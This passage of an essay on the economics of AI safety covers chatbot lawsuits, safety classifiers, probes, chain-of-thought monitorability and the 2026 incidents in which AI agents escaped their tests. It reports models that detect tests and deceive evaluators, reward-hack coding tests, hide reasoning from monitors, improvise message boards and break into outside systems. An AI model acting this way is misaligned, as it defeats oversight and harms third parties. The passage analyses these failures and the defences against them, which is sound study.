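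Lawsuits can also alert a company to harm that its sales figures don't show. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes suits against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Families allege that the company designed its bots to be addictive, and that the bots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. Ordinary commercial measures would count these teenagers as very good customers because they kept coming back.

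The first prominent suit, against Character.AI, came in October 2024. In November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators were also pressing it by then, so the suits weren't the only cause. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle several of the cases. OpenAI has faced similar claims since August 2025, when the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued it over his conversations with ChatGPT.

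Thirteen months is far longer than the 16 hours xAI took to switch off Grok's public replies. A settlement also leaves other companies without a ruling on what the law requires of them. Strauss and colleagues note that Meta loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its bots even after the suits against Character.AI had begun. A court can help only if a family survives and can trace the harm to a particular product, so lawsuits are a poor safeguard against a catastrophe.

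### What buyers can't see

Individual buyers learn little about rare failures from their own use. Suppose one company's agent does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, and a rival's does so in one out of 100,000. A customer who runs 5,000 tasks a year with the worse agent has a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous act. With the better one, the chance is 95%. Most customers of both companies will therefore see no dangerous act, and they will choose by price or speed even though one agent acts dangerously ten times as often.

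The companies are in a better position to find dangerous behavior. If 500 million people each gave the worse agent one task a week, it would do something dangerous 50,000 times a week, and the company would have a record of every case. Finding those cases would still depend on what the company looks for.

Deception of an evaluator is harder to detect because the test records look fine. It can also increase sales. Suppose a bank requires an outside safety test before it buys an AI system. An honest model fails 2% of the questions. Another model recognises that it is being tested and passes them all, but would fail 10% of the time in ordinary use. The bank buys the second model, and competition rewards the deception until someone at the bank catches it or the testers improve. Customers also couldn't see OpenAI's agents break out of their testing environment in July 2026, because the agents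 weren't working for customers.

Business customers do notice some kinds of deception, particularly when they can check the work another way. A coding agent may write a program that passes its tests without solving the problem, for instance by storing the expected answers. The customer finds out when the program fails on a case the tests didn't cover. Programmers complained that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this, and when Anthropic launched the Claude 4 models in May 2025, it advertised them as 65% less likely to take such shortcuts. The market seems to have worked properly here, because the fault annoyed customers and could be measured.

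Customers can reward a company only for removing the cheating they notice. If an agent cheats 100 times and its users notice 80 of them, a company that eliminates those 80 will hear no more complaints, even though the 20 that were hardest to detect remain. A method that makes a model more honest in general would also remove many of those 20, but customer surveys wouldn't show this benefit, so a company might not pay extra for it.

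### What companies publish about released products

If companies looked hard for problems that their customers don't report, some of that effort should appear in their research. Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as work on safety or reliability. The companies' safety research mostly concerned aligning and testing models before release. A keyword search of all the papers found that only about 4% of the companies' work and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk uses and harms after release, such as medical advice, persuasion or misinformation.

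The gaps follow commercial interest to some extent. The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, after adjustment for shared authorship. Their lead was only 28 papers to 24 on hallucinations and other errors of accuracy, which paying customers notice, but 53 to 8 on misinformation, spam and phishing, whose victims are usually other people. On sycophancy, addiction, persuasion and similar effects on users' behaviour, the universities had 16 papers and the companies had 6, and none of the companies' papers covered addiction or emotional attachment.

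These are small numbers from a search of titles and abstracts, so a few misclassified papers would change them noticeably. Companies also do plenty of work they never publish. For example, OpenAI had staff studying emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update, but that work wasn't yet part of its pre-launch checks.

Strauss and colleagues blame concern about existential risk as well as commerce. They think this concern draws attention to speculative dangers inside the model and away from its effects on people now. This seems to conflict with Critch's view that companies neglect the risk of extinction because customers don't pay them to prevent it. The two views are compatible if much of the companies' alignment research also improves their products, as human-feedback training did.

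Their findings suggest that harms after release are neglected, so P0 is probably low. But an outside researcher would need the companies' conversation logs to study these harms, and logs that reveal harm could be used against the companies in court. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers and auditors graded access to such records, with legal protection for companies that share them. They compare this to the rules that require American banks to report suspicious transactions and protect them from lawsuits when they do so in good faith. Without something similar, outside researchers may be unable to study these harms.

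### Repairing the symptom or the cause

Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a repair fixed the cause of a problem by testing the product in conditions the repair didn't cover. Asking Grok a question in French was enough to tell, while testing Bing would require a conversation of 20 questions.

The best evidence on GPT-4o comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiments on imagined quarrels. The replies they used as examples of sycophancy came from a November 2024 version of the model, five months before the notorious update, so going back to an older version could remove the excess but not the tendency. In May 2025 OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings were good. Unlike a limit on questions or a deleted instruction, this changes how the company makes its decisions, but its value depends on the tests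 that followed.

Commercial pressure can probably correct failures that happen often, that customers recognise quickly and that hurt the customers themselves, such as threatening replies, wrong sums and code that doesn't run. A safety researcher who works on making these failures less frequent is probably replaceable, because the company will soon be working on them anyway. But the company may not look for the cause. Suppose a fault produces 1,000 complaints a week, a $100,000 patch would stop 990 of them, and finding the cause would cost $5 million. The company will buy the patch, which leaves only ten complaints a week to justify spending the $5 million.

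The cause may still matter to other companies and later models. Bing copied its users' tone, xAI instructed Grok to do so, and OpenAI's thumbs-up signal rewarded GPT-4o for agreeing with users. These look like versions of one problem, in which a chatbot built to please its user adopts the user's views. A method that let a model stay friendly without giving in to its user might have helped all three companies. Each had a reason to fix its own embarrassing failure within days, but much less reason to pay for research that its competitors could use.

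## Which safety methods companies have adopted, and what they cost

If cost decides which safety methods companies use, the methods in their products should be cheaper than those found only in research papers. Companies have published enough figures to test this on a few methods. They measured most of the costs themselves, and they probably write more about methods they kept than about ones they abandoned.

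### Anthropic's classifiers

The weapons filters that Karnofsky's colleagues worked to get into Anthropic's products are the best-documented case. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guarding a chatbot with two programs. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as it is written and can cut it off partway. To train them, the researchers wrote a list of rules, the "constitution", which allows explaining topics such as high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generated thousands of examples of both allowed and forbidden content.

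An early prototype of the classifiers was hard to break but refused too many harmless requests. A chatbot guarded by a later version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automatic tests, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The later version took 23.7% more computing to run and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests.

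Sharma and colleagues considered these costs low enough for a product. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Leike, who once thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a model sold through an API, is an author of both papers. Anthropic had nevertheless deployed classifiers of this kind in May 2025, when it activated its stronger protections against misuse for weapons. The deployed classifiers may have cost less than the published version, but Anthropic evidently didn't wait for the cost to fall to 1%.

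The price then fell quickly. In a post on its alignment blog, Anthropic described reusing calculations that the chatbot was already making, and its best method added only about as much computing as one extra layer of the model. Cunningham and colleagues built on the same idea in three steps:

- They replaced the two programs with one that reads the request and the answer together. This caught more attacks but cost 50% more.
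- They put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed only about 10% of conversations to the expensive one. Together with other engineering savings, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.
- They replaced the cheaper classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside the chatbot as it writes. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system costs about 3.5% as much as the original pair of programs.

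If the original pair of classifiers added 23.7% to compute, the new system adds about 0.8%. This is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports.

The new system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic that began in December 2025. The trial was a shadow deployment, meaning that the system ran on real conversations without changing the answers. Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop in refusals from the original classifiers, but most of that drop came before the probes were added. The older pair of programs refused only 0.073% of requests when Cunningham and colleagues measured it again, and the system without probes refused 0.036%. Adding the probes made the classifiers much cheaper to run and harder to break, but slightly more likely to refuse.

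Anthropic used classifiers first and made them cheap afterwards, when it had a large computing bill to reduce. Many methods in use would be cheap even if companies had ignored cost when choosing them, because engineers work hardest to reduce the costs their company is already paying.

### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind also uses probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the cost of a chatbot. Their best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only when the probe's score was uncertain gave better results than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

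Probes add little computation because they reuse calculations the chatbot has already made. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on it needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of a word). Running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

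Developing a probe can still be expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests did badly on very long ones, and that training on long requests cost more than ten times as much. They had to design new kinds of probe that could learn from short requests and still work on long ones. In Leike's terms, this extra design work was a development tax they accepted to avoid a performance tax. By January 2026, their findings had helped Google put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

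The history of probes supports both sides of the argument about replaceability. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced simple probes in 2016 to study what a network had learned, long before companies had chatbots to protect. Ten years later, Anthropic and Google published very similar systems in the same month. OpenAI had described a related system in 2025, in which a fast filter picks out conversations about biology for closer checking. Once companies wanted to screen all their traffic, several found cheap ways to do it, so an outsider who started on the same problem in 2025 would probably have been replaceable. But the companies' engineers relied on basic research that had no obvious commercial use when it was published.

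### Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning

Another safety method is to avoid penalising a reasoning model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning steps it records. Developers can monitor these steps for signs of cheating or sabotage, but if they penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and still misbehave. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers therefore argued that developers should avoid such training, even if this gives them a less capable or less well-behaved model. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls the resulting loss of training efficiency or performance a "monitorability tax".

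In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues) asked frontier companies to consider how their development decisions affect the ability to monitor models' reasoning. Its co-authors included staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies tried but failed to hide their models' reasoning from the programs that grade the models' work during training.

According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a grader that could see the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of the training attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, a similar mistake affected 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that an earlier error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6.

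OpenAI found its mistakes by building a system that searches training runs for them. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported no clear loss of monitorability, and OpenAI kept its policy. Redwood Research's reviewer said OpenAI's evidence had removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. He still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to leave out rare signs of dangerous aims.

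Neither company seems to have broken the rule to save money, since following it takes no extra computing. Training runs are complicated, and a grader can easily receive text that it shouldn't. A company that adopts a nearly free method may still have to pay to check that its engineers are following it.

### When a cheaper design raises the tax

A developer can also make a model harder to monitor without grading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

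OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitors relied on the model's reasoning, some of that drop could have occurred because Astra's reasoning revealed less of its misbehaviour.

One possible cause is a design called recurrent depth, which OpenAI used for part of Astra. An ordinary reasoning model writes down each step and reads it back before taking the next one. With recurrent depth, the model passes data through the same block of layers several times before writing anything, so some of its reasoning never becomes text. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, Kahn (2026) cites studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computation. He adds that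 hidden reasoning makes a model harder for competitors to copy.

Those savings raise the tax on keeping reasoning readable. By Leike's measure, a company that gives up a design needing 50% less computing incurs a 100% tax, because it uses twice as much computing as it has to. If the saving is 90%, the tax is 900%. These figures are for the design in general, and Astra uses it only in part. Still, an ordinary design that carried no tax can come to carry a large one once somebody invents a design that needs much less computing.

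Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep Astra's reasoning legible. If so, OpenAI gave up part of the saving from recurrent depth for safety. He also said monitoring might become harder for reasons that don't depend on the model's design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which he co-wrote, partly supports him. It reports that models with better basic training can solve more problems without writing any reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. But some design changes also helped models reason without writing. OpenAI expects these trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor, although its measures are only rough proxies for monitorability.

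### A costly method without a known user

OpenAI has also studied a way to regain some monitorability. For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), it trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much basic training as the smallest, and tested them on GPQA Diamond (science questions), AIME 2025 (mathematics) and Codeforces (programming). A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and monitors could predict the small model's behaviour better.

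The small model takes more computing to run because it writes many more tokens. If it needs a quarter as much computing per token but writes eight times as many, its answers take twice as much computing, a tax of 100%. They may also be slightly worse. The size of the tradeoff is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and didn't count the time users would spend waiting.

OpenAI says companies may have to pay this tax as they use better models for more important tasks. No company is known to have replaced a large model with a smaller one for this reason. OpenAI's experiments also suggest a cheaper option, asking the model follow-up questions about an answer and monitoring the reasoning it writes in reply. A company could limit this to suspicious answers, much as it sends only suspicious conversations to an expensive classifier.

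### What safety training does to reasoning

Classifiers and probes don't change the model, so they can't lower its score on a mathematics test unless they wrongly block an answer. Safety training does change the model and can make it worse at other things. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured this on models that had already learned to reason. Training on a set of short refusals, called DirectRefusal, lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points in a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and by 14.64 points in another model, LIMO. Training on a different set, SafeChain, lowered accuracy less but left the models less safe than DirectRefusal did.

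Much of this loss may come from the training examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that a model loses ability when it learns from reasoning written by a different model or a person, because the style doesn't match its own. Rewriting the examples to match the model improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for one set of examples, DirectRefusal, and by 21.2% for another, R1-ACT. However, these gains are relative to ordinary safety training. If that training cuts a model's score from 70 to 50, a 30% improvement raises it to 65, still five points below its original score.

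*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* found the same pattern in earlier work, where better methods reduced the loss but left a slight one. *SAVeR²* aims to eliminate it. Its method first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training problems of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check.

These experiments add safety training to a finished reasoning model, and most were run by researchers who can't repeat a frontier company's whole training process. A company can include safety from the start, which may reduce the model's performance less. OpenAI says it changed Astra's early training data as well as its later grading, and that Astra both handles unsafe requests better than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Because Astra is also a more capable model, the comparison can't show how good it would have been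 without the safety work.

### Cost against adoption

The table puts the methods with documented use beside the one without, along with a promise that Anthropic withdrew.

| Method | Company | Cost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for cyberattack requests | Google DeepMind | Less than 1/10,000 of the cost of a language-model check | In Gemini by January 2026 |
| Classifiers for weapons requests, newer version | Anthropic | About 1% more computing; 0.05% of requests refused | Month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025 |
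| Classifiers for weapons requests, 2025 version | Anthropic | 23.7% more computing; refusals up 0.38 points | Classifiers of this kind in service since May 2025 |
| Not grading a model's reasoning | OpenAI, Anthropic | A possible loss of performance, but no extra computing | Company policy, with accidental breaches |
| Monitoring all of Astra's work with tools for outside users | OpenAI | "Significant" computing, in OpenAI's words | Since September 2026 |
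| Smaller model that reasons for longer | None known | More computing, longer waits and slightly lower ability | No known use in a product |
| Promise to pause if protections fall behind | Anthropic | Potentially years of development | Withdrawn in February 2026 |

Cost predicts adoption well for the cheapest and most expensive methods in the table, but it doesn't explain the ones in between. Google uses the cheapest method, no company is known to use the smaller, slower model, and Anthropic withdrew the promise that could have delayed it by years. In the middle of the table, Anthropic adopted classifiers when the published version still added nearly a quarter to computing costs, and OpenAI monitors Astra at a cost it calls significant, even though customers already complain about high prices.

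Cost may have more influence on how widely a company uses a method than on whether it adopts it. Anthropic's classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's monitoring of Astra covers tasks in which the model uses tools. Each company concentrated its spending where it expected the worst harm. Covering five subjects separately would double the bill if each check added 20%, but would raise it by only 5% if each added 1%.

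### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's pause commitment is the clearest case of a company giving up a costly safety measure. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training or hold back models if its protections didn't keep up with the models' capabilities. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment and left only promises that depend on what competitors do.

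The promise to pause imposed almost no burden in 2023, when no model was close to the thresholds that would have triggered a pause. By 2026, Karnofsky thought that meeting the policy's security standard might require a pause of several years. The classifiers, by contrast, were most burdensome for Anthropic at the beginning and much less so a year later. A company may not know how burdensome a promise about the future will become, and it can still withdraw the promise before having to act on it.

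Anthropic published its cheaper classifiers in January 2026 and dropped the pause commitment a month later, with much the same leaders, staff and public image, so a sudden loss of interest in safety would be an odd explanation for both decisions. But the decisions differed in more than cost. Anthropic argued that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front, which is a reason to doubt that the promise would make anyone safer. No similar objection applies to a classifier. The company also lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, and a small computing bill is much easier to justify on uncertain evidence than the loss of years of work.

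Competition also added to the cost. But a frontier company can withstand a weeks-long pause on its own when it has a clear enough reason, as OpenAI did in 2026 after its agents attacked other companies.

### Staff, reputation and ease of use

Staff who care about safety seem to matter most while a safety method is still expensive. Anthropic's safety researchers invented the classifiers and then cut their cost, and Rohin Shah, who had debated the value of such work with Critch years earlier, co-wrote Google's paper on probes. A company without such people might have waited for another company to publish a version that added only 1% to compute costs. But safety staff can't always persuade their employer to pay for a method, and they can leave or lose their jobs.

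Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, who are listed first on the 2025 paper on monitorability. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, they had been raising concerns that OpenAI was making its models' reasoning harder to read. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but OpenAI now has fewer people inside it arguing for keeping its models' reasoning readable despite the drawbacks.

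Concern for its reputation can influence a company only when outsiders can see what it is doing. Anyone can notice a chatbot that refuses too much, but the public learned about Astra's design from a news report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied publicly that the company cared deeply about monitoring and had limited the design. OpenAI had already built the model before Adler wrote, so his criticism can't have caused that limit, though the company may have expected such criticism.

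A company can also do less than it publicly pledged. In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the pledge. The main drawback for OpenAI is the risk of exposing secrets, which cheaper computing won't reduce.

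Ease of integration is hard to separate from cost, since much of what a company spends on a method is engineers' time. Anthropic can change what its classifiers block by editing their constitution and retraining them, without changing the chatbot. A probe needs access to the model's internal calculations, which is simple for Google but impossible for a customer who can only send requests to Gemini. Engineers could easily replace a large model with a smaller one, but companies have a strong commercial reason not to. Not grading the chain of thought costs little but has proved surprisingly hard to do consistently, so an outside researcher could probably help more there with a better way to detect accidental grading than with a way to reduce computing costs.

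For recurrent depth, competition between companies may matter more than the engineering. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard for readable reasoning.

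## What regulation and crises have led companies to adopt

Developing costly safety methods early is worthwhile only if a law or a crisis later makes companies want them and the early work saves time when that happens. Companies have faced similar demands over air pollution, and historians and economists have studied when the technologies that met those demands were invented.

### Ozone and smoke

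In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, started looking for substitutes. According to Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), DuPont largely stopped in the early 1980s, when further limits in the United States no longer seemed likely, and resumed in 1986, when an international agreement looked likely. Before stopping, its chemists had identified probable substitutes, including HFC-134a, which later replaced CFCs in car air conditioners. But these compounds cost more to make, and customers had no reason to pay the difference.

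In 1986 DuPont said it could supply CFC substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. One of them, HFC-134a, went on sale in the early 1990s, roughly on that schedule. So DuPont knew from the research of the 1970s which compounds to try, but still had most of the work to do, including safety tests and building factories. The economist Eugénie Dugoua later found that patents and scientific papers on CFC substitutes increased greatly after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Critch's claim that early research makes a demand harder to refuse fits this history better, because rivals could hardly call substitutes impossible once the largest producer had said they were feasible.

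Scrubbers wash sulphur dioxide out of a power station's smoke. Battersea Power Station in London had one in the 1930s, but American power companies installed very few until the Clean Air Act of 1970 led to limits on sulphur emissions. Margaret Taylor, Edward Rubin and David Hounshell studied decades of patents and found that regulation, or the expectation of it, prompted more invention than public spending on research did.

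The form of the rules affected what people invented. From the late 1970s, new American coal plants in effect had to install a scrubber that removed up to 90% of the sulphur. The economist David Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run, since plants gained nothing by removing more than the rules required. A 1990 law instead gave power companies a limited number of permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and companies that emitted less could sell their spare permits. Inventors then began designing scrubbers that removed more sulphur.

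Popp also compared the United States, Japan and Germany. Inventors responded mainly to their own country's rules, and they did plenty of new work even on problems that foreign inventors had already tackled. Early research still gave later engineers something to build on, and American patents on controlling nitrogen oxides drew heavily on earlier foreign ones.

Sometimes companies can't adopt a method until something else changes. Eugene Houdry patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, but lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. American carmakers fitted converters widely only from 1975, when the law required much cleaner exhaust and petrol stations had begun selling unleaded fuel.

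### What OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using tasks that included some no model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck found flaws in the software around them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers.

OpenAI already had programs that checked models' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these programs covered many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after improving its monitors by studying what the agents did.

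Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know how significant that behavior was. They rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, and within days the agents had a new message board.

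A less public problem had already led OpenAI to build a similar safeguard. On 20 July, the day before it announced its role in the break-in, OpenAI said it had paused an internal model that worked on long tasks after the model took actions it shouldn't have. Before restoring access, OpenAI built a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user. When it replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor.

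After the break-in, OpenAI extended monitoring to far more of its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Like Anthropic's newer classifiers, the monitoring works in stages. Probes check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger programs, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI expects staff to stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

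OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. Much of that computing is used during training and tests, where no customer is comparing prices. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model is connected to tools. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools and most other settings.

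On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and it began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already said that models at that level would need safeguards during development. Some of the demand therefore came from a threshold OpenAI had set 16 months earlier, and not only from the break-in, although OpenAI might have applied the threshold less strictly in a summer with fewer incidents.

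### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Engineers had to move many other Astra workloads into more secure environments before running them, and they moved safety and alignment work first.

These delays allowed time for better isolation. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines and behind several layers of network controls. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack these defences.

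On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a fault in the network's settings and got limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command.

Eight days after that incident, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

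Safety cases are partly a product of disasters. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and a public inquiry led Britain to require a safety case for every offshore installation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed the same approach for AI well before OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI's guidelines combine this old idea with practical rules. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. Developers would store agents' records so that nobody could alter them, and would keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff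 or customers later use a model.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September and said in November that it had introduced them. It admits that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

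### What Anthropic had already started

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests for similar failures. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days later, on 23 July, and found three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress.

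Anthropic paused external hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. It took about a month to build a classifier that detects a model trying to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the internal and external tests then resumed, along with most of the training. The company also asked outside testers to monitor their runs continuously and to check that every task was solvable, because agents often look for a way around an impossible task.

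Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By the company's account, this was part of an effort that began in early April, prompted by the growing abilities of its Mythos model and its own growing use of agents. Product teams stopped work on most new features, and most of the teams involved had met their targets by early summer, before anyone outside knew of a break-in, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* listed the transfer among the changes Anthropic was making after the incidents.

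Anthropic had also spent about a month that spring repairing the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Some of the tasks rewarded models for cheating, and engineers were producing new ones faster than reviewers could check them. The company froze all changes, flagged more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them.

To see what this work might have prevented, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models didn't behave as badly in the same simulations. This is good evidence that flawed tasks can produce dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show how many of those tasks would have stayed in use without the freeze.

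Anthropic had a commercial reason to do some of this, because customers dislike agents that cheat. But the freeze and the transfer of engineers fit poorly with the view that companies make large sacrifices only after a public crisis, since both came from staff who anticipated problems. The effort still did not cover the evaluations that outside organisations ran, where the incidents happened.

### Which methods were ready

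Nearly everything the two companies did in 2026 used a method that already existed in some form.

| Measure | What existed before July 2026 | Who had developed it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring models' reasoning and actions (OpenAI) | Monitors on many training runs and most internal coding | Company staff and outside safety researchers | All internal deployments that use tools, as of November |
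| Isolated training environments (OpenAI) | Sandboxes that could reach shared services | Mostly computer-security engineers outside AI | No live internet access during frontier training |
| Classifier for escape attempts (Anthropic) | Classifiers for other dangers | Anthropic | In use since August |
| Safety cases (OpenAI) | Decades of use in other industries; proposals for AI by 2024 | Safety engineers and AI researchers | In use by November; quality unknown |
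| Moving about 150 engineers (Anthropic) | The transfer itself, from April | No new technique | Most teams had met their targets by early summer |
| Training pauses (OpenAI) | A policy of requiring safeguards at dangerous levels | No new technique | Ended after two weeks in summer and 11 days in autumn |

Having a method ready didn't always save much time. Anthropic built its escape classifier in about a month, so an outsider who had spent 2025 developing one would have sped up its adoption by a few weeks at most. The formula's P0, the chance that a company would be using the method without her, was already high. Virtual machines and firewalls were also already widely available, and OpenAI's difficulty was moving a huge research operation onto them.

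Keeping models' reasoning readable is a better case for early work. Researchers had been urging developers since 2025 not to penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought. In July 2026 the agents still reasoned openly, and the technical report describes them as highly explicit about their attempts to trick the automatic graders. If earlier training had taught them to conceal such plans, the monitors that OpenAI extended in August would have had less evidence to use. A company can install monitors in a few weeks, but only if its model's reasoning is readable, much as catalytic converters needed unleaded petrol.

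Other methods weren't ready, and companies couldn't develop them quickly once the crisis began. Anthropic wrote in September that it hadn't found misalignment this severe in its audits before release. It has added tests for the specific behaviour, including a faulty hacking task with no permitted solution, but says finding a model's most worrying behaviour in advance remains difficult. OpenAI says that during training it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. Both companies would have had a strong reason in August to use a reliable method for detecting such behaviour if researchers had found one before 2026.

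### What laws and agreements require

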